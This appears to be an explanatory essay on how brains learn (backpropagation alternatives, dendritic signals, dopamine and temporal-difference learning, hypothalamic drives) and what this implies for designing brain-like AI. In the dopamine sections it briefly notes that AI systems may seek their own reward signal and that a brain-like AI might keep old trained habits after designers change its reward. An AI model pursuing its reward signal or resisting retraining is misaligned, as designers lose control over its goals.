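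Digits are an easy test, however. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) compares the best results for several brain-inspired rules and shows that plain feedback alignment does far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A newer rule modelled on dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, competes with backpropagation on smaller image collections and can train transformers. But the paper lists no demonstration of this rule on the full ImageNet collection or on a language model of GPT's size. Some networks that communicate in pulses, as neurons do, perform well on ImageNet, but their designers trained them with a form of backpropagation.

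The brain could still use a better version of feedback alignment. But a learning rule that works well in a computer may not exist in any animal, so researchers have also looked for teaching signals in living neurons.

### Teaching signals in dendrites

Pyramidal neurons, the main neurons of the cortex, have basal dendrites around the cell body and a long apical dendrite that reaches towards the surface of the brain and ends in a tuft of branches. Inputs from earlier stages of processing tend to arrive near the cell body, and feedback from other areas tends to arrive at the tuft. Some theorists suggest that the tuft receives a teaching signal and keeps it separate from the information the neuron is processing. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* found in simulations that a network of neurons with this separation could change its synapses in a similar way to backpropagation, using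 only information available at each cell.

To look for such signals in an animal, researchers need to know which neurons should become more active and which less, and nobody knows this for natural skills. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by inventing a skill. They chose 8 or 10 neurons in each of six mice and divided them at random into two groups. Activity in one group rotated a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other rotated it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got a drop of sugar water. The researchers initially set the difficulty so that about half of the attempts would succeed by chance, and all six mice improved over 14 days.

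The researchers used fluorescent markers to compare activity high up in each neuron's apical dendrite with activity close to its cell body. In the helpful group, the dendrites were more active than expected from the cell body's activity when the error was shrinking, and less active when it was growing. In the unhelpful group, the opposite happened. These differences appeared in all six mice. A single signal broadcast to every neuron would have affected both groups in the same way, so the neurons received signals that depended on their role in the task.

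These signals are weak. A computer program could use them in the last two seconds of a trial, before the outcome, to tell successful trials from failures 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the team activated inhibitory cells that suppress the tuft, the opposing signals disappeared and the mice's learning suffered. This is evidence that the dendrites are necessary for learning, but the inhibition also made the neurons less active in general, which might itself have disrupted learning.

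Francioni and colleagues say it is unclear how much the signals change synapses, rather than help the mouse control the pattern from moment to moment. They also don't know where the signals come from. The signals followed whether the error was growing or shrinking, while standard backpropagation uses the error itself.

An experiment published in June 2026 makes it harder to rule out that dendritic signals help control what a mouse is doing, rather than help it learn. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) trained mice to lick a left or right spout after a sound, then moved both spouts to the right. A mouse that licked right in its old way now hit the left spout. Such errors rose from 6% to 42% of the trials in which the mouse should have licked right. Sometimes the mouse then tried again in the correct direction, and sometimes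 it gave up or repeated the mistake. Some tuft dendrites were strongly active when the mouse corrected itself, but not when it made the same mistake without correcting it. A pure error signal should have appeared in both cases. The dendrites' activity might guide the correction, or it might help the neuron learn which correction to make next time. Francioni's mice could also have been correcting the pattern as they went, so their dendritic signals have the same two possible explanations.

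Dendrites also differ in how their synapses change. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama watched individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning to press a lever to a certain position for water (abstract in Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments*, 2025). Synapses on basal dendrites got stronger if they were active when the neuron fired, as Hebb would have expected, while those on apical dendrites got stronger if they were active together with neighbouring synapses. When the researchers blocked the neuron's firing, the basal synapses strengthened less but the apical ones were unaffected.

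A single neuron can therefore follow two learning rules at once. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* quotes Komiyama as saying that this "fundamentally changes" how researchers understand credit assignment. That seems too strong, because the experiment shows which synapses change but not whether the changes are the right ones for the task. Wright and Komiyama (2025) are more cautious in *Your brain doesn’t learn the way we thought*, where they say they don't know exactly why or how neurons use different rules. An earlier experiment supports the split between compartments. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) taught mice to fear a sound, and the response to it grew in the tuft but not in the basal dendrites.

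A complete theory also has to explain how errors get from one brain area to the next. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which models that compute errors in the dendrites failed with more than two areas. The paper's own model computes errors in separate neurons in the upper layers of the cortex, where many experiments have found cells that respond when events differ from expectations. It approximates backpropagation across many areas, with connections based on those in the visual cortex of macaques, and makes predictions that experiments can test.

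### Changing activity before connections

Another group of theories starts from predictive coding, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and tries to reduce its prediction errors. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue that predictive coding networks learn in a different order from backpropagation. Backpropagation changes the connections first, which changes the neurons' activity the next time. In predictive coding networks, the activity first settles into a pattern that fits the correct answer better, and the connections then change to preserve that pattern. They call this prospective configuration.

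Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose that seeing the river activates one middle neuron, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and that all connections and activities start at 1. The prediction for sound should now be 0 and the one for smell should stay at 1.

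Backpropagation weakens the connection from the middle neuron to the sound, but it also weakens the connection from the river to the middle neuron, which the smell prediction depends on too. With a learning rate of 0.2, both connections fall to 0.8. The next time the bear sees the river, its sound prediction improves to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but its smell prediction, which was already correct, falls to 0.8.

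In prospective configuration, the middle neuron's activity h first settles at the value that minimises the total squared error:

E = ½[(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²]

The three terms measure how far h is from the value predicted from the river, what the bear hears and what it smells. The minimum is at h = 2/3, where the smell prediction is too low, so the network strengthens the connection to the smell and weakens the other two. With a learning rate of 0.5, the sound prediction falls to about 0.65, close to the earlier result, but the smell prediction falls only to 0.93, so the bear forgets much less about the salmon.

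Song and colleagues found similar advantages in larger networks, especially when the network had to learn from one example at a time, from few examples or in changing conditions. They also tested the theory against existing human data. In one experiment, participants moved a stick while a force pushed it one way on a blue background and the other way on a red one. Later, feeling the "blue" push on a red background changed how they moved the next time the background was blue. Prospective configuration reproduces this result because the push reactivates the neuron that represents the blue context before any connection changes. Under backpropagation, that neuron stays inactive and its connections don't change, so the model fails to reproduce the result.

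This is decent evidence against plain backpropagation as an account of human learning, but weaker evidence for prospective configuration in particular. The experiments used behaviour and brain scans, not measurements of synapses, and more abstract statistical models had already explained some of the same results. Predictive coding also needs roughly matching forward and backward connections, although Song and colleagues think these could develop by themselves if synapses slowly decay. The two theories also overlap, because learning is equivalent to backpropagation if the connections change after only the first few steps of settling. The dendritic signals don't decide between the two theories, because Francioni and colleagues say they could fit target propagation, a method that Song and colleagues link closely to prospective configuration.

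### Does an engineer need the brain's learning rule?

Neuroscientists have strong evidence that synapses change with experience, sometimes after a single event, and that the brain uses more than one rule to change them. They disagree about whether the cortex approximates backpropagation, uses something like prospective configuration or does something nobody has thought of. The answer may also differ between regions. In the cerebellum, which helps fine-tune movement, many researchers think that fibres from the brainstem deliver error signals directly. Even there, *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* describes a proposed rule that contradicts the accepted one and that existing eye-movement data do not support.

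Engineers who only want a capable AI probably don't need to know how the brain changes its synapses. Backpropagation already trains very capable networks, and an engineer could copy the brain's wiring or its reward function and still train the network with backpropagation. The brain's learning rule might still be useful because people learn from far fewer examples and are less prone to forget old skills when they learn new ones. Prospective configuration has shown some of these benefits in fairly small networks, but its settling phase takes a lot of computation on ordinary hardware.

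An emulation would need the actual rules by which synapses change, at least if the emulated person is to keep learning. A scan that recorded the strength of every synapse would leave out these rules, which can differ between synapses on the same neuron.

The learning rule could matter more for copying human motives into a brain-like AI than for making the AI capable. In the bear example, the two rules produced different expectations about salmon from the same experience. Two learners with the same innate drives and the same childhood might likewise come to care about somewhat different things if one learned by backpropagation and the other by the brain's method. None of these experiments tested whether such differences would be large enough to affect a person's values, so engineers who copy the human reward function but not the human learning rule can't yet assume that they will get human-like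 goals.

A designer who wants an AI to have a goal that no human has had doesn't need to reproduce the results of human learning, so they can choose whichever learning rule is easiest to control. Backpropagation has the advantage that engineers know exactly how it works, though they may still not know what a trained network has learned.

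## Dopamine and the reward signal

A learning rule needs some measure of how well things went. Dopamine is the best-studied candidate for the signal that makes the temporary mark on a recently active synapse permanent. The neurons that release it are in the midbrain, and many send fibres to the striatum, a group of structures beneath the cortex that helps an animal choose what to do. According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, the burst of dopamine that follows an unexpected reward strengthens connections onto certain striatal neurons if those connections were active just before the reward.

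The most influential theory of what this dopamine represents came from computer science. In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference (TD) learning, building on psychologists' models of how animals learn. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how programmers used TD learning to train a master-level backgammon program, and how neuroscientists then found what looked like the same calculation in monkeys' brains. TD learning is the best-supported link between learning in brains and learning in machines.

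### The temporal-difference error

A TD learner adjusts its value function at every step, without waiting to see how everything turns out. It compares its estimate of future reward before a step with its estimate afterwards, and counts any reward it got on the way. The difference is the TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of the situation the learner has just left, V(s′) is the value of the new one, r is the reward received in between, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The learner changes V(s) by δ times the learning rate. This raises V(s) if δ is positive, which means things went better than expected, and lowers it if δ is negative.

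Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. The learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 1. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so for simplicity the value of waiting for it stays at 0. On the first trial the light has a value of 0, so the error when the juice arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The light's value rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and on the third it is 0.25. By the fourth trial the light's value is 0.875, so if the experimenter withholds the juice, the error is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875.

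| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 |

As the monkey learns, the error moves from the juice to the light. By the fourth trial, the light itself produces a positive error, because it raises the monkey's expected reward from 0 to 0.875.

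Value can spread further back in the same way. If a door always opens before the light comes on, the door's value doesn't change on the first trial. On the second, the light already has a value of 0.5, so the step from door to light produces an error of 0.5 and the door's value rises to 0.25. Similarly, a rat in a maze may take a wrong turn and only discover the mistake many steps later, at a dead end. With enough practice, TD learning can lower the value of the wrong turn itself.

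### What the monkeys' neurons did

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this formula with recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the burst came at the light instead, and the juice had no effect. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons almost stopped firing when the juice should have come.

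These responses match the errors in the table. The neurons' silence is the most persuasive evidence, because it came more than a second after the light, when nothing was happening that the monkey could see or taste. Something in its brain must have kept track of when the juice was due. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons showed each of these responses. They responded in much the same way to apple and juice, but a puff of air on the hand or salty water in the mouth didn't trigger the same bursts.

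Other laboratories have since found similar signals in several species and with different recording methods. Dudhabhate and Costa think the resemblance between dopamine and reward prediction errors is probably among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. But this finding covers only part of the formula. For the monkeys, r was juice, and the recordings don't explain how innate drives make juice rewarding.

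### Producing the signal artificially

Experimenters produce the dopamine signal themselves to test whether it causes learning, since recordings alone can't rule out that the bursts might only accompany it. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and found that the rats would press a lever repeatedly for a pulse of current. Pathways connected with dopamine neurons are among the best places for such an electrode, according to Schultz and colleagues, and rats often prefer the current to food or sex.

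An electrode excites every kind of cell near its tip, but optogenetics can target one type of neuron. Researchers genetically alter those neurons so that they fire when light reaches them through a thin fibre. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) used this method to test whether dopamine could produce learning where there would normally be none.

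They relied on an effect called blocking. A rat first learns that a sound means sugar water. The experimenter then adds a flashing lamp to the sound and gives the same sugar water as before. The rat learns little about the lamp, even though sugar follows it every time. TD learning explains why. It changes predictions only when there is an error, and the sound already predicts the sugar, so there is no error when the sugar arrives.

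During the training with sound and lamp together, Steinberg and colleagues made the rats' dopamine neurons fire for a second each time the rats got sugar. If dopamine is the error signal, this should have had the same effect as sugar that was better than expected. The next day they showed the rats the lamp alone. Rats that had received the stimulation spent more time at the sugar port than rats whose neurons had been stimulated between trials, or rats without the genetic change. The difference was clear on the first test trial, but over all three trials it was only a trend.

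In another experiment, the researchers replaced the sugar with plain water or with nothing, and stimulated the neurons when the sugar was due. Rats normally soon stop visiting the port once the sugar is gone. The stimulated rats kept visiting much more than the others did, and some of the difference remained a day later, without further stimulation.

Stimulating dopamine neurons can also change monkeys' preferences. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (a 2019 review) describes an experiment in which one picture led to juice and another to the same juice plus the stimulation. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer the picture that led to the stimulation. Dudman reports in *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* that bursts of natural strength, timed to coincide with a reward, can be enough to start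 and maintain reward-seeking, so the effect need not depend on optogenetic bursts being far stronger than natural ones.

### What does a stimulated animal want?

This is partly encouraging for anyone who hopes to choose an AI's goals. The lamp gave the rats no new information, and the experimenters could have used a different lamp or a smell. Someone who controls the training signal can evidently attach a mammal's behaviour to almost any cue.

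It is less clear what the animal ends up pursuing. *The causal role between phasic midbrain dopamine signals and learning* describes animals that learned to poke their noses into a hole when the only result was a burst of activity in their own dopamine neurons. Steinberg's rats also worked for the stimulation when the team later offered it by itself. If such a rat is after the stimulation, it should abandon the hole as soon as it finds a quicker way to get the same thing, even though an experimenter may think it has learned to value the hole. AI systems that seek their own reward signal raise the same problem.

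The rat may also want neither. A burst of dopamine might strengthen whatever the rat has just done, even if the rat has no idea that the burst is something it could get. We can't tell which of these possibilities is true by watching the rat poke the hole.

Steinberg and colleagues checked whether stimulation made the sugar itself more attractive. They stimulated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats drank one of two flavoured drinks, grape or tropical punch. Afterwards the rats liked both flavours as much as before, so the stimulation had taught them about a cue without changing which drinks they liked. The monkeys did change their preferences, but they were choosing between pictures that predicted a drink, while the rats were choosing between the drinks themselves.

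*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* raises a further doubt about what dopamine bursts teach the brain. In three experiments with rats, cues that came before artificially triggered dopamine bursts didn't become valuable in themselves. The rats instead learned which event followed which, even when neither event was worth anything to them. If that is the general rule, dopamine helps an animal learn how events are connected, and the animal works out what to want from that knowledge and its current needs. An engineer who copied this system and sent the copy a burst after every honest answer might then teach it what tends to follow an honest answer without teaching it to care about honesty.

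A designer of reward functions sets the reward, r, and the learner subtracts its own prediction to get the error, δ. The experiments also differ from this, because if the TD theory is right, Steinberg's team set δ directly. Normally, the error shrinks to zero as the light comes to fully predict the juice, and the light's value stops rising. If stimulation held the error at 1 whatever the animal expected, the light's value would rise without limit, by 0.5 on every trial at a learning rate of 0.5. Some researchers explain drug addiction by an error like this, which learning does not reduce, though Dudhabhate and Costa note that the idea is much disputed.

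### Looking forwards or backwards

The main recent challenge to the TD theory came from Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They think animals learn mostly by looking back. When something important happens, such as a reward, the animal searches its memory for cues that came before it more often than chance would explain. In their view, dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth finding.

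Looking back from a reward can give a different probability from looking forward from a cue. If a bell rings 100 times, and food follows 50 of those rings and never comes without the bell, the chance of food after a bell is 50%, but the chance that a bell came before the food is 100%. In most laboratory tasks these two probabilities rise and fall together, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the theories should make different predictions. They measured dopamine in mice in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the evidence for prediction errors is strongest, and report that the results of all eleven went against TD learning in its usual form.

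In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. A TD error should be largest for the first few drops, when the sugar is a surprise, and then fall a little as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they can't have needed time to learn that sugar is good.

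In another test, mice learned that sugar came three seconds after a tone, and the team then permanently lengthened the delay to nine seconds. The mice soon adjusted their licking. A TD learner that discounts later rewards should value the tone less after the change, and its error should dip at three seconds when the sugar fails to appear. The dopamine response to the tone stayed about the same, and there was no dip at three seconds.

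A third experiment tested whether value passes back from one cue to an earlier one, as in the example of the door and the light. Mice learned that one cue led to a second and then to sugar, while the researchers suppressed the dopamine neurons from the second cue until the sugar arrived. Suppressing the error signal should have kept the second cue from gaining any value to pass back to the first. All the mice still learned the task and came to show a dopamine response to the first cue.

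Defenders of TD learning have two kinds of answer. One, given in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, is that the backward-looking theory has trouble explaining some results. The writer's laboratory had used virtual reality to teleport mice closer to a reward or farther from it. Dopamine rose briefly when the mice jumped towards the reward and fell briefly when they jumped away. The formula predicts this because V(s′) − V(s) is the change in value from one moment to the next. Jeong and colleagues said their model could reproduce the result, but when the writer ran their code, its signals didn't match. The model also needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine falls further when a reward with a 90% chance doesn't arrive than when one with a 10% chance doesn't.

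The other answer is that Jeong's team tested only simple versions of TD learning. To use the formula, a modeller has to decide what counts as a situation, and in particular whether the time between trials has its own value. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, designed an experiment in which this decision matters. Mice learned that an odour, A, was followed by water 75% of the time. Some mice then began to get extra water without warning. Others got the same amount of extra water, but always after a new odour, C.

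In both groups, half of all the water now came after odour A, so a simple backward-looking calculation gives the same answer for both. But mice given unannounced water licked less in response to odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell substantially. When odour C announced the extra water, licking hardly changed and the dopamine response fell much less. TD learning can explain this if waiting has a value. Unannounced water raises that value, so odour A is less of an improvement on waiting. If odour A used to raise the value from 0 to 0.75 and waiting is now worth 0.3, the increase is only 0.45. When odour C comes before the extra water, it gets much of the credit, so the value of waiting rises less.

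But this works only with a suitable description of the wait. TD learning predicts no change in either group if the wait is given no value, and a fall in both if the mouse times the whole wait perfectly. Jeong and colleagues had already objected that modellers can choose whatever description fits, which makes the theory very hard to refute. Qian's team can partly answer this, because artificial networks they trained by TD learning developed a similar description on their own.

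In 2026, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defended the backward-looking theory by suggesting that mice treat odours A and C as the same cue, a smell that comes before water. When every drop of water follows one of the two odours, the mice have no reason to learn that smells predict water less well. That would explain Qian's result, but the assumption was added after the result was known.

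In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues, including Jeong, report a result that is harder to reconcile with TD learning. They taught mice that a short tone meant sugar, with a gap of either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. Mice with the short gap took 94 trials on average to learn, and mice with the long gap took about nine. Both groups therefore needed roughly an hour and a half, so having ten times as many trials in that time did not help the short-gap group learn faster. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the short-gap group and fewer than four in the long-gap group. The researchers found the same kind of scaling when mice learned to expect a shock.

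In ordinary TD learning, the modeller picks the learning rate. The formula doesn't make it ten times larger when rewards are ten times rarer, but a learner that updates by looking back from each reward can produce this scaling naturally. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, propose another theory, in which learning depends on how much a cue reduces the animal's uncertainty about when the reward will come.

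No current theory explains all of these results. The results from the teleporting mice are good evidence that dopamine follows changes in value, and Burke's results in mice are good evidence that the standard account of how fast animals learn is wrong. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to either improve the TD framework substantially or give it up.

Engineers can keep using TD learning while the dispute continues, because it works in machines whether or not mice learn that way. The dispute matters more to someone who wants to copy the way people acquire their motives. If the mice learned nothing from the extra trials, for instance, then rewarding a brain-like AI for kindness a thousand times an hour might do no more than rewarding it a few times.

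### More than one kind of error

The formula produces a single number, and Schultz and colleagues saw in 1997 that this could be a weakness. An animal that learns only that things went better than expected, and not in what way, might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. Much of the later work suggests brains use several signals.

Dabney and colleagues (2020) proposed, in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, that different dopamine neurons signal different versions of the TD error. They took the idea from AI, where programs often do better if they learn the whole range of possible rewards and not only the average. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A neuron that gives equal weight to good and bad surprises settles on a prediction of 5. If it gives good surprises three times the weight, it settles on 7.5, because 3 × (10 − 7.5) equals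 7.5 − 0. If it gives bad surprises three times the weight, it settles on 2.5. Together, such neurons can distinguish this gamble from a certain reward of 5. In recordings from mice, dopamine neurons differed in how large a reward had to be to register as better than expected, and those that needed larger rewards gave more weight to good surprises.

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine release in rats followed errors in predicting neutral cues, with no reward to gain, as well as errors in predicting reward. This fits the evidence that artificially triggered dopamine release can teach a rat which event follows which. An engineer who treated every dopamine signal as reward would therefore misread some of them.

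Fruit flies have an even clearer division of labour. Their learning centre, the mushroom body, is divided into compartments, which Adam Marblestone writes in Asterisk are supplied by about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. These neurons respond to various features of the fly's internal state and to some outside cues. Mammals' dopamine neurons also vary in their genes, connections and activity, and the ones whose activity looks most like a reward prediction error mainly supply the nucleus accumbens and the area around it. If a brain-like AI needed the same variety, its designer would have to write many training signals and decide which part of the system each one should train.

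At least one dopamine signal in mammals seems unrelated to whether an action was worthwhile. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a sound was high or low. They recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum. It rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and it didn't respond to rewards that were larger or smaller than expected. This rise shrank as the mouse practised, and grew again when the mouse made a familiar movement after an unfamiliar sound.

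This is how an error about actions should behave. If a mouse has gone left after a sound half the time and goes left again, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it goes left 90% of the time, the error is 0.1. When the researchers stimulated dopamine in this region as the mouse made its choice, the mouse became more likely to make the same choice after that sound later in the session, but it neither sought out nor avoided places where it received the stimulation. Stimulation in and around the nucleus accumbens, by contrast, didn't strengthen the link between sound and choice, but when mice were free to choose either port, they came to favour the one where they received it.

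A learner with only this kind of error would repeat whatever it did first, and in the researchers' simulations it never learned the task. Adding this error to a reward prediction error sped up learning. The reward system found the right response, and the repetition system took it over and stored it. In the mice, too, switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum made little difference early in training but a large difference once the mice were experts. That region also responds to threats such as loud noises, and the researchers don't yet know how the two functions are related.

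Habits stored in this way can last a long time. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on the corresponding region in primates, where learned responses persisted for more than 100 days without reward. A brain-like AI with a similar system might keep acting on its old training long after its designers gave it a new reward function, and they could easily mistake the habit for a goal.

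## Innate drives and how they attach to learned concepts

Before the brain can compute a reward prediction error, something in it has to determine what counts as a reward. Byrnes argues that the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, do this. They make up less than 10% of the human brain by volume. Most of the rest, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, belongs to what he calls the Learning Subsystem.

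In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety 2. “Learning from Scratch” in the Brain*, Byrnes proposes that the Learning Subsystem's outputs are no more helpful to an animal at birth than random outputs would be, and that they improve only with experience. He compares the subsystem to a memory, which is valuable to an animal even though it starts out empty. The genome still supplies the cortex's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and the speed at which each part learns, so the cortex isn't a blank slate.

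The Steering Subsystem works from birth. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to a circuit for running away, so a mouse doesn't have to learn the response from earlier attacks. Some of these circuits change with experience, but only in narrow ways. For example, one in the hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it wins.

The Steering Subsystem also trains the rest of the brain. The cortex may learn in similar ways in squirrels and people, but Byrnes suggests that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while a person's rewards gaining status. He admits this is oversimplified. If it is roughly right, an engineer could keep the learning machinery and replace the rewards, which is necessary for choosing a brain-like AI's goals.

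### Three kinds of drive

Byrnes thinks an AI would need a few innate drives just to become intelligent, and curiosity is his main candidate. A system that knows nothing can't work out that exploring is useful, so it needs a reward for exploring. It may not need that reward later. An AI trying to invent a better solar cell would look for new information because it had learned that information helps, so its programmers could probably switch off its curiosity drive. Curiosity alone might leave an AI studying the shapes of clouds forever. Byrnes therefore expects it to also need a drive to attend to people, language or technology, like the brainstem mechanisms that seem to direct newborns' attention to faces and speech.

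Humans have many other drives, including hunger, pain, disgust, awe, fear of spiders and the social drives behind love, guilt and loyalty. Byrnes thinks intelligence doesn't depend on these. A brain-like AI would have them only if researchers found out how they work and persuaded developers to put them in.

Programmers can also invent drives that no animal has had, such as a reward for a rising bank balance. Byrnes expects them to do this by default, because it is the obvious way to get an AI to do a particular job.

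It isn't clear which drives intelligence needs. A baby's interest in voices helps it learn language, and may also be part of how it comes to care about people. But it is possible to pay attention to people without caring about them, and a drive to look at faces would be as useful to a con artist as to a nurse. An AI could have every drive on Byrnes's list of necessary drives and still be indifferent to the people it watched.

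Some of the necessary drives might also come from the cortex. Curiosity, for example, might be a drive to reduce prediction errors, which the cortex already computes. Byrnes replies that people don't behave as though they mainly wanted to avoid surprise, since they seek out novelty and rarely spend all day in a dark room. He accepts that signals from the cortex feed into the reward, and that assigning a circuit to one subsystem is partly arbitrary when it spans both.

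### Small groups of cells that produce drives

Experiments on rodents provide the best evidence that the hypothalamus contains drives. One group of its neurons promotes hunger and another produces fullness, and neuroscientists identify each by the genes it uses. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety 13. Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts*, Byrnes writes that when an animal is short of food, the hunger neurons seem to make it feel hungry, start rewarding the cortex for finding food, and reduce the animal's fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. According to *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, researchers have been equally successful at finding small groups of hypothalamic cells that control aggression, parenting and sociability.

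The urge for company is a useful test because it seems closer to human values than hunger does. For *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), working in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, housed adult female mice alone for up to five days. They then returned each mouse to a sister for ten minutes and measured how long the two interacted. Mice of all six strains sought more contact after isolation. The longer they had been alone, the more contact they sought. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

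The team then recorded from neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus. Some cells were active while a mouse was alone and fell silent as soon as it had company. Others did the reverse. Neither group responded this way to food, unfamiliar females or being held up by the tail.

To find out whether these cells cause the behaviour, the researchers controlled them with light. Turning on the isolation cells made mice that already had company seek more of it. Turning them on before a reunion made the mice more sociable afterwards, and longer stimulation had a larger effect. The mice also avoided a chamber where the researchers turned the cells on, so the cells' activity seems unpleasant. Turning the cells off made lonely mice less interested in company.

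Turning on the reunion cells made isolated mice seek less contact, as if they had already had enough. Mice also preferred the chamber where the cells were turned on. But turning the cells off didn't make isolated mice seek more contact. The method may have left some of the cells on, or mice may have other ways of registering that they have had enough company.

The isolation cells have separate connections for different parts of the drive. When researchers stimulated only the fibres that run to the habenula, a region that handles unpleasant experiences, mice avoided the place where this happened but didn't become more sociable or eat less. Stimulating the fibres that run to the hunger area reduced eating but didn't make mice avoid the place or become more sociable. The reunion cells connect to the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons, and dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens when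 mice met again. The drive people call "loneliness" therefore has several parts, which an engineer might be able to copy or leave out individually.

Most of these experiments used only six to ten mice, but the results from recording, switching on and switching off are consistent with each other. An earlier study, *Amylin-Calcitonin receptor signaling in the medial preoptic area mediates affiliative social behaviors*, had already linked the same part of the hypothalamus to friendly contact between female mice. Nobody has done comparable experiments on people, but it is reasonable to infer that human loneliness works in a similar way, because the hypothalamus is much alike across mammals.

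Liu and colleagues also asked how a mouse's brain detects that it has company. Mice spent three days behind a perforated divider, where they could hear and smell their sisters but not touch them. When reunited, they sought about as much contact as mice that had been completely alone. Touch mattered most. Isolated mice preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, and after running through the cloth tunnel 30 times they sought less contact with other mice. Running through the bare tunnel had no such effect. Soft cloth quietened more than 90% of the isolation cells recorded and excited about 35% of the reunion cells.

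So the innate part of this drive responds largely to being stroked by something soft, which in nature is usually another mouse. In a laboratory, a piece of cloth can partly satisfy the drive even though the mouse is still alone. Anyone who copied this circuit into an AI to make it value companionship would be copying a rough substitute for companionship, and would have to explain how an animal with this drive comes to care about particular companions. The cloth also had less effect on some mice than on others, and one of the two main strains showed no preference for the soft tunnel, even after longer isolation.

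### What the mouse atlases add

If the genome writes the drives into the Steering Subsystem, that part of the brain should contain a lot of specialised machinery, while the learning parts could use more repetitive components. Two maps of the mouse brain published in December 2023 fit this prediction. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) sorted about 4 million cells by the genes they used and found 5,322 types. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most types. The cortex and closely related regions had only an intermediate number, although they take up 4 to 15 times as much space as any other major region.

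*The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) found 4,998 cell types using different methods. The midbrain was the most diverse region, followed by the hypothalamus and then the two main parts of the hindbrain. In *Asterisk*, Marblestone takes this as a sign that much of evolution's innovation was in the steering circuits.

The atlases list types of cell, though, not drives. Much of the variety could serve breathing, posture, digestion and other functions unrelated to training the cortex. Yao and colleagues also found that the many types in the hypothalamus and brainstem resemble each other more closely than the fewer types elsewhere. A single area of cortex often had more types than a single cluster of cells in the hypothalamus, so the high total partly reflects how many small, distinct areas the hypothalamus and brainstem contain. A collection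 of separate innate circuits would explain this pattern, but other explanations would fit too.

### Does the cortex really learn from scratch?

One of Byrnes's reasons for thinking so is that newborn babies seem to rely on the brainstem. He cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. But experiments on babies are hard to interpret. Two respected books report that newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, yet babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. And by three months a baby has been awake for about 4 million seconds, so even a very early ability may be learned.

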